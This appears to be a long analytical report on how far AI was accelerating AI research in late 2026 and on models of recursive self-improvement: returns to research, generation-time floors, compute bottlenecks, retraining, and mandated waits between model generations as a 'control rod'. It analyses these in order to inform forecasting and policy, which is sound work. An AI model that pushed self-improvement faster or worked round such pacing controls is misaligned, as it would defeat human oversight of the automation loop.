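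Companies could try this on a small scale by choosing projects at random, keeping people out of them for a few weeks and comparing the results with those of other projects. They could also run both experiments whenever a researcher overrules an AI's choice, and record which was more useful. If the researchers' choices did no better over hundreds of cases, their judgement would no longer be adding much. The trials would have to include long projects, because a poor choice of direction may go unnoticed for months.

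The available evidence from 2026 suggests that AI would have failed to do this research on its own. At OpenAI, between January and July, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed and a person would have needed four to eight hours to do. Some of those agents might have succeeded without help. But agents needed more human steering as the tasks became more complex, and the research that leads from one generation to the next takes months.

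## How much of AI research AI was doing in late 2026

A company can need people at every stage of its research and still make progress much faster than it would without AI. Measuring the speedup requires comparing its recent progress with its progress before AI did much of the work, and AI companies keep most of the data needed for this secret.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The most detailed study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, working the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Lorica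 (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers.

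The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The tests are also getting too easy for the newest models, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

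Anthropic's progress doesn't fit a single jump once its internal models, which the public has never used, are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos, its largest model family, and otherwise progressed at the old rate.

The difference between a one-time jump and a faster underlying rate matters because only a faster rate also shortens the later steps. Both may have happened. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matched the data quite well.

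### The share that AI accounts for

METR guessed that AI help caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI help adds about 0.7 times the old rate and everything else adds about 0.2.

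The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The forecasters derived this from METR's figures, so it isn't independent evidence. The result surprised them, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. The estimate also put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and was the biggest single reason they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

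The factor of 1.7 is relative to Anthropic's own past. Relative to what its staff could have done in 2026 without AI, the factor is about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.2), because the other causes would have raised the rate to about 1.2 anyway.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. The removed material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

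Publishing all the evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to read it. I consider the doubling probable and the 80% an informed guess.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy formally defines a large acceleration, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause.

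In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and called a factor above 2 plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

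In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic told investors in early November that it might be about to meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met it. It based this claim on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement therefore doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the pace.

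The dispute over whether the speedup is above or below a factor of 2 matters for the policy but makes almost no difference to how long research takes. A month's progress at the old rate takes 15.2 days at a factor of 1.97 and 15 days at a factor of 2.

### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, the loss of its base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

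*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

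At the new rate, loss falls as much in nine months as it would have in more than five years at the old rate. OpenAI's models did not make five years of ordinary progress in nine months, so the sevenfold figure can't measure overall progress. The figure is so high partly because the old rate was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI's models improved mainly through later stages of training that loss doesn't measure, especially reinforcement learning, which taught them to reason at length before answering.

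A LessWrong user offers an explanation that requires no help from AI: OpenAI had built up an overhang of unused research and computing power. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power that it had not been able to put to work before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

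The size and timing of the break also suggest that AI wasn't the main cause. AI help that makes research two or three times as fast can't by itself make loss fall seven times as fast. And the break came in February, when AI help was probably much weaker than in the autumn. One of the AI Futures Project's calculations assumes that AI made Anthropic's research only 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. AI may well have sped up the development of the later models in the series, but thirteen data points aren't enough to separate its contribution from that of extra chips or a repaired training method.

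OpenAI would have to publish the computing power used to train each model before anyone could separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs. If loss at a given amount of computing power has fallen faster since February, then better methods have contributed, not just bigger training runs. Someone would still have to find out whether people or AI discovered those methods.

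Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, since OpenAI admits it had little text to test on. The comparison may also be affected by a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens.

Other measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more output before they answer. If so, a better base model may raise test scores by less than its loss suggests.

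Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thinks loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing limits on it.

A new training method can shorten a step even if AI did nothing to invent it. Epoch AI found that capabilities had sped up earlier on three of four measures, around the time developers began training reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine-learning tasks and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers had probably not trained their models for that setting.

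### What people say about their own speed

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy but unreliable, because people are poor judges of it. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from open-source software projects they knew well, and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

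AI tools have improved enormously since that trial, so its estimate of their effect is out of date. The size of the developers' error is still useful to know. They thought AI had cut an hour's work to 48 minutes, when it had lengthened it to 71 minutes.

METR had trouble repeating the trial because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. They kept those tasks out of the experiment, and these were probably the ones where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. It also became unclear how to count time, since a developer who supervises agents on three tasks at once for an hour could be counted as spending either an hour or twenty minutes on each. The raw results showed some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought that developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considered its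 data very weak evidence of how much more.

Surveys inside the companies have further problems. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. But it criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of the work.

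The staff's more recent answers suggest the opposite. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. If they overestimate by the same proportion as the developers in METR's first trial, the true figure is about 8. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error, since the people, tools and work are all different.

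Such errors carry over into forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the automation of coding partly from how much AI speeds up software engineers. It subtracts 1 from the speedup factor, estimates how long the result takes to double, and extrapolates. If engineers report that AI makes them three times as fast when it actually makes them twice as fast, the result is 2 instead of 1, and the forecast is too early by one doubling time.

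### Faster coding, faster research, faster progress

A factor of 12 for researchers and a factor of 2 for progress can both be right, because they measure different things. Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. Merging is a stricter test than passing automatic checks. METR's *Notes* record that project maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents write for a popular benchmark.

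Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much code, but that doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then by Amdahl's law, faster coding alone can at most double the number of experiments, which should need only twice as much code. So either the staff found ways to use more code for each result, or much of the additional code must be worth little.

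Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, takes the more favourable view. On standard economic assumptions, he argues, the extra code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A simple version of such a model shows how this could be. If code can partly stand in for other work, and coding has a share $s$ of the total, then eight times the code multiplies research output by

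$$8^s$$

This figure is 2 if coding is a third of the work and about 2.8 if it is half. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. One reader reported that AI let their team test more product ideas in code, but they found good ones about as often as before.

Cotra works in the opposite direction, from progress back to researchers. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as from better algorithms, and AI help has so far sped up mainly the algorithms. If algorithms supply a share $a$ of progress at the old rate, and overall progress becomes $P$ times as fast while computing power grows as before, the algorithms must be improving

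$$1 + \frac{P-1}{a}$$

times as fast. For a doubling of progress, this is 3 if algorithms supply half of it and 2.5 if they supply two thirds. Cotra allows for 2 to 3, since it is uncertain how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with a fixed supply of chips, research speeds up only by the square root of the researchers' speedup. To improve algorithms two to three times as fast, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now they may have to work about ten times as fast. Each person would then do ten days' work in a day, which would help the company much more than hiring ten times as many people.

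| What is faster at Anthropic | How many times as fast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor | 8 | The company's count |
| Researchers' work, as they report it | about 12 | Informal staff reports |
| Researchers' work, as progress implies | 4 to 9, perhaps 10 | Cotra's calculation |
| Improvement of algorithms | 2 to 3 | Cotra's calculation |
| Overall progress on well-specified tasks | about 2 | METR's estimate |
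| Overall progress, AI's part only | 1.7 | Lifland and colleagues' estimate |

The agreement between the staff's 12 and Cotra's 10 is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the square root. If chips mattered less and researchers more, a smaller gain in researchers' speed would explain the same progress, and the staff would be exaggerating. If chips mattered more, even a factor of 12 might be too small to explain it.

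### Gains that leak away

These losses were the main objection to a runaway intelligence explosion raised by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argued that AI helps build better AI, but that much of the gain is lost before it reaches the next model.

Cotra's calculation supports his point that much of the gain in researchers' speed is lost before it reaches overall progress. When researchers work 9 times as fast, algorithms improve 3 times as fast and overall progress only doubles. The losses also grow as research speeds up. On the same assumptions, with algorithms supplying half of progress, quadrupling the original pace would require algorithms to improve 7 times as fast and researchers to work 49 times as fast as they originally did.

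Davidson (2026), who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, notes in *Updates from METR report* that faster researchers have already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running short of computing power. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, which some economists hold. On those views, extra research labour should have made little difference without more chips for experiments.

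It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that starts to matter somewhat later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scale, so researchers can't discover their value until they have more chips. METR saw nothing that would obviously stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks from the public version.

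METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Researchers told METR of "signs of life", hints that it might do so soon. So Lambert's leak is real, but it has not prevented a substantial acceleration. Whether the leak will keep the acceleration from sustaining itself depends on what happens at higher speeds than anyone has measured.

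### What a month of human research is worth now

A month of human-only research saves less calendar time as the speed multiplier rises, and the estimates above give a rough figure for late 2026. If overall AI progress is 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimates, and algorithms supplied half of progress at the old rate, then research on algorithms goes about 2.4 times as fast as before. Work that would have taken people a month then takes 12 or 13 days.

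METR's low figure of 1.3, with 80% of the acceleration credited to AI, gives about 20 days, and its high figure of 3 gives about 7. If AI's contribution to overall progress in May 2026 was only 1.2, the same month of work would have taken about 21 days then, and its value would have fallen by two fifths in half a year.

A discovery that spares Anthropic this work brings its next model forward by about nine days rather than the full 12 or 13, because algorithms account for only about 70% of progress at the current pace, and the discovery doesn't make training runs larger any sooner. Before AI help, the same discovery would have gained the company about 15 days.

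These are averages over all research on algorithms. Sparing people a month of work saves less where AI does most of it, and probably saves more in the parts of model training that still depend on people's judgement. The multiplier is likely to be lower for most other developers than at Anthropic, so a month of human-only work is likely to be more valuable to them, though METR's lower figure for the whole field doesn't show how much of the difference comes from AI help.

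If all research at Anthropic stopped for a month, however, the company would still lose a month of research, including as much work on algorithms as its researchers could once do in about 2.4 months without AI.

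## How long the steps run by AI would take

Anthropic's progress doubled while people still did the most important parts of model training. Once AI does nearly all of the research, each step could take far less time than the one before, about the same time, or more. Better AI shortens a step by supplying more and faster researchers. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. The balance between these effects determines how much time anyone can save on the later steps, and whether an intelligence explosion happens at all.

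### Returns to research

Take a company whose AI can do all the work of its researchers and whose stock of chips is fixed. The amount of AI labour it has is

$$L = C \times A$$

where $C$ is its computing power and $A$ is efficiency, the amount of research labour it gets from each unit of computing power. If the AI researchers double $A$, the same chips run twice as many of them. An improvement that makes each researcher more capable also counts as a doubling if it adds as much to research as doubling their number would.

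Returns to research, $r$, is the number of times $A$ doubles when total research effort to date doubles. The definition uses total effort because technology builds on everything people have already worked out. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that doubling a field's workforce overnight doesn't immediately double its level of technology.

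To double efficiency, the researchers have to multiply total effort by $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. They also have twice as much labour to do it with. Each doubling therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If $r$ is exactly 1, they stay the same length, and if it is below 1, they get longer.

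Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last. The table compares this example with cases where $r$ is higher.

| Doubling of efficiency | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
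| 2 | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| 3 | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| 4 | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 441 days | 30 days | half a day |
| All ten | 4.5 years | 10 months | 2.7 months |

Pass-through is 1 in every column because, with fixed chips, efficiency grows at a speed proportional to $A^{2-1/r}$, which depends only on the level reached and not on the date. The value of $r$ affects how much time there is to save. When $r$ is 3, the last six doublings take 12 days in total, so speeding them up can't save a month. When $r$ is 0.7, the tenth doubling alone takes more than 14 months, and shortening it by a tenth saves 44 days, which is longer than the whole first doubling.

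Progress starts quickly even in the slow column, where $r$ is 0.7. The first five doublings take about 300 days and make AI roughly 30 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with how much the best AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including the gains from new chips.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson estimated $r$ from human research by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research effort grew. For image recognition, they cite Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth in the number of programmers, about 7% a year, which gives 4. They advise treating that result with a lot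 of skepticism.

Most of these figures cover only ways of getting the same result with less compute. Eth and Davidson thought that improvements made after the main training run might raise $r$ by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities might plausibly double it again, which gave them a range of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because people made past discoveries with a growing supply of chips, which an AI company with a fixed supply would not have.

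Each doubling takes twice as long as the last at the bottom of this range, and about 70% as long at the top. The adjustments are guesses, and any of them could move the estimate across 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software alone would keep progress accelerating if people did nothing to slow it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate, which falls almost exactly at the threshold for accelerating progress. It assumes that AI does a growing share of research, but not all of it, and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the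 company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if the returns to both are above 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07, because each year AI became about 2.5 times as efficient while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. For capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people, and that the returns are 3.45. Both estimates of returns are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

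Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. Efficiency is also the hardest part to measure. One of his sources, based on the falling price of running openly available models, implies that efficiency grows 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counts only improvements that work at any scale, implies 1.1-fold. Taken alone, the first estimate would put the returns for efficiency at about 1.4, and the second would put them at about 0.1.

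The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need and assumes that people will always do some of the tasks, so it describes the handover better than it describes research done entirely by AI. It also counts an AI with better research taste than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

Whether $r$ is just above or just below 1 also affects the date of the endpoint less than the word "explosion" suggests. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 8.2 months at an $r$ of 1.07 and 10.3 months at 0.99. The difference becomes large only over many more doublings. Forty take 19 months at 1.07 and 46 months at 0.99.

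### When generation times stop shrinking

Efficiency can double several times within a single generation, so doubling times can shorten without generations getting shorter. Ord describes a feedback loop that always takes the same time to complete but brings a larger proportional gain each time. The doubling time falls towards zero, while the generation time stays the same.

He shows that the generation time is what decides whether capability can become infinite at a finite date. According to his theorem, this happens if and only if

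$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

where $T_n$ is the length of generation $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ is the gain in capability that it brings. The proof is short. Finitely many finite gains never add up to infinity, so infinitely many generations have to fit into a finite time. And if the gains add up to some limit, capability can't pass that limit however many generations there are.

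Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on shrink too slowly for capability to become infinite in a finite time, because their sum eventually passes any number. Times of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 months and so on shrink fast enough to allow it, since they add up to about 1.6 months. Bigger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, $T_n$ is $1/n$ and each generation multiplies $A$ by $2^A$, yet capability is finite at every date. In another, $T_n$ is $1/n^{1.01}$, and capability becomes infinite in a finite time even though each generation adds only $1/n$ to $A$.

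The time needed to reach a fixed level hardly depends on whether the $T_n$ add up to a finite total. A thousand generations take about 7.5 months if $T_n$ is $1/n$ months and about 7.3 months if it is $1/n^{1.01}$ months. If each generation brings the same gains in both cases, the second sequence, whose total is finite, would reach a level a thousand generations away only a week earlier.

Ord expects the fastest loops, such as an agent rewriting its own scaffold, to soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same, so he doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If generation times reach a floor and each generation improves capability by a constant proportion, he expects an explosion to go through several phases. Growth starts exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, generation times fall towards machine speed and the growth rate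 climbs. Once they reach the floor, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

If steps have a floor, a length they can't go below, people can still save or lose time in the later ones. Suppose the invented chain of 12, 8, 6 and 4 months has a floor of 2 months, and the endpoint is AI 13 instead of AI 5. The eight extra steps take 2 months each, or 16 months in total, which is longer than the first step. If developers have to repeat a training run and one of these steps takes 4 months, the endpoint comes 2 months later. If they halve the floor before the first of the eight, it comes 8 months earlier.

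It would help to know how close companies are to such a floor. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

### Training each new model

The time it takes to train a new model could set a floor on how long each generation takes, but more efficient training methods can shorten it. If a method halves the computing power a model needs, developers can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time, provided that they can spread the training over enough chips at once.

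Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this choice to work out how much retraining slows an explosion. In its central case, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to an $r$ of 1.25 in the formula above. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so the most extreme scenarios slow down the most.

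A simulation in the same research note gives a much larger delay. If the first training run lasts 100 days, capability in the model becomes infinite after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. The delay is larger because the simulation starts with AI research fully automated and software progress at about ten times its 2025 pace, while training still takes as long as it did in 2025. The 20% figure assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. Anthropic's gradual acceleration makes the smaller delay more likely, but only if training runs are getting shorter too.

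If the first run in the simulation lasts 30 days instead of 100, the explosion takes 10 months instead of 16. The end comes 6 months sooner, 2.6 times the 2.3 months saved on the first run, because the change also speeds up all the retraining that follows. The 2.6 is therefore not the pass-through of a single saving.

Developers can improve AI without training a new model, by giving an existing one better tools or prompts, or by running it more cheaply. Forethought leaves most of these improvements out of its estimates that include retraining, and acknowledges that they could allow a much faster explosion.

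The need for training data may also lengthen the steps, since human experts can't supply data for abilities no human has. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* concludes that AI would have to produce this data itself, which would slow an explosion but not stop it.

### How far fixed chips hold AI researchers back

A company with millions of AI researchers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits what any amount of labour can do.

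Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, software alone leads to an explosion only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

To estimate the elasticity, they measured how computing power per employee at AI companies changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The simple version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace computing power. The other version, which counts experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, gave −0.10, which is statistically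 no different from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

An explosion looks possible in one version and nearly impossible in the other. The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest models grew so fast that large experiments became more expensive.

The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.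 Anthropic's acceleration is probably better evidence against an elasticity near zero, for the reason Davidson gave.

Algorithms that work only at larger scale may account for most past progress. Tadepalli cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In that analysis, changes whose benefits depend on scale supplied a 2,700-fold gain, and everything else supplied only about 2.6-fold. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might therefore lose the main source of past progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says this could make an explosion less likely. But it adds that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software improves, which points the other way, and it considers the net effect unclear.

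In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a company whose research is run by AI takes about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next if it loses nine-tenths of its computing power, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. Progress first falls to a tenth of its earlier pace, because the company has to cut training, experiments and the number of AIs doing research. It then partly recovers as better algorithms get more out of the remaining chips. This estimate relies on a poll of AI researchers about how much computing power matters to their work.

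A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in computing power means that research speed rises with roughly the 0.78 power of computing power, a stronger dependence than the square root used earlier for human-led research. New chips would therefore still reduce an early time saving after AI takes over, but the shorter the AI-run steps, the closer the result comes to the month-for-month claim. With hardware growing 2.5-fold a year on a fixed schedule, a month saved at the start of the AI-run period brings the endpoint forward by about 27 days if the endpoint is two months away, and by about 15 days if it is a year away.

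### If progress fades before the endpoint

Even if $r$ starts above 1, it must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what fixed hardware can do, and at that limit more research brings no improvement. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect this limit to lie just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and are probably far from the cleverest possible. That first AI would also probably need far more computing power for its training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests there is a lot of room for better methods.

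If $r$ is instead 0.7 from the start, efficiency in the formula still reaches every level eventually, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Ten doublings take 4.5 years and twenty take about 91. Chips would not stay fixed for that long, so the date of the twentieth doubling would depend mostly on new hardware, and saving a month on the first doubling would hardly change it.

If progress is fading, finishing a step early doesn't stop it from fading, because the remaining problems are just as hard. To turn fading progress into an explosion, somebody would have to raise $r$, for example by finding a new kind of AI with much more room for improvement, or by having AI improve its chips as well as its software.

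Davidson and colleagues also consider adding chips to the feedback loop, since AI could design better chips and robots could eventually build more of them. The returns from these loops add up, so an $r$ of 0.7 from software and 2 from chip design would total 2.7. They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% for software and chip design combined, and at about 90% if AI and robots also take over chip production. These are rough guesses about what is technically possible, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

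If an intelligence explosion needs new chips, its steps would be much longer, because factories have to make the chips each round and builders sometimes have to finish the factories first. Even late steps would leave plenty of time to save, but mostly in manufacturing and construction. A better AI model that arrived a month early would bring the endpoint a month closer only if the chip designers or builders had been waiting for it.

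## Deliberate delays between generations

Shortages of chips or staff lengthen a step, but people can also add time on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that developers must slow down, though he opposes stopping. He outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models.

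Suppose AI 1 is ready today and each generation takes 30 days. AI 7, six generations later, is ready on day 180. Now suppose developers have to wait 75 days (the middle of Amodei's range) after finishing each system, and do nothing in the meantime. Each generation then takes 105 days, and AI 7 is ready on day 630. A total of 450 days of waiting has delayed AI 7 by 450 days, so pass-through is 1, as it was for time saved.

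A wait of fixed length slows a fast sequence proportionally more than a slow one. If the six steps took 30 days, 15 days, 7.5 days and so on, they would take about 59 days in total without waits and 509 days with a 75-day wait at each step. No step could take less than 75 days, however good the AI became. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and may lengthen the wait over time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström multiplied 14 days by six generations and got a total delay of 84 days, which he considered hopelessly inadequate.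 He meant his assumptions to be generous to Amodei. Six generations may be far too many, and he assumed that no progress happens and no overhang builds up during the waits.

### Work that continues during the wait

Under Amodei's proposal, only the newest model has to stay out of the research. People and older models can carry on. Say that with the older models, research goes at a fraction $q$ of the speed it would have with the newest one. In a wait of $W$ days, the developers then get through work that would have taken $qW$ days with the new model, so a step that would have taken $T$ days takes

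$$T + (1 - q)W \text{ days}$$

and pass-through is $1 - q$. The table shows the six 30-day generations with 75-day waits.

| Speed of research during the wait, compared with using the new model | Length of each step | AI 7 is ready on | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 days | day 630 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 90 days | day 540 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 75 days | day 450 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the developers finish the next system on the day the wait for the previous one ends. If the older models are any better than in that row, the developers finish before the wait ends, and the simple formula no longer works.

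Suppose capability grows smoothly, doubling every 30 days when the newest AI does the research, and the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the AI doing it. If a rule makes developers wait 60 days before using each new AI for research, progress settles at one doubling every 60 days. At that pace, the best AI they may use is half as capable as the newest, so research goes half as fast. Six doublings take about 370 days instead of 180, including a slow start when the rule comes in and researchers have to go back to older models. The rule therefore delays the endpoint by about 190 days, roughly half of the 360 days that six full waits would add.

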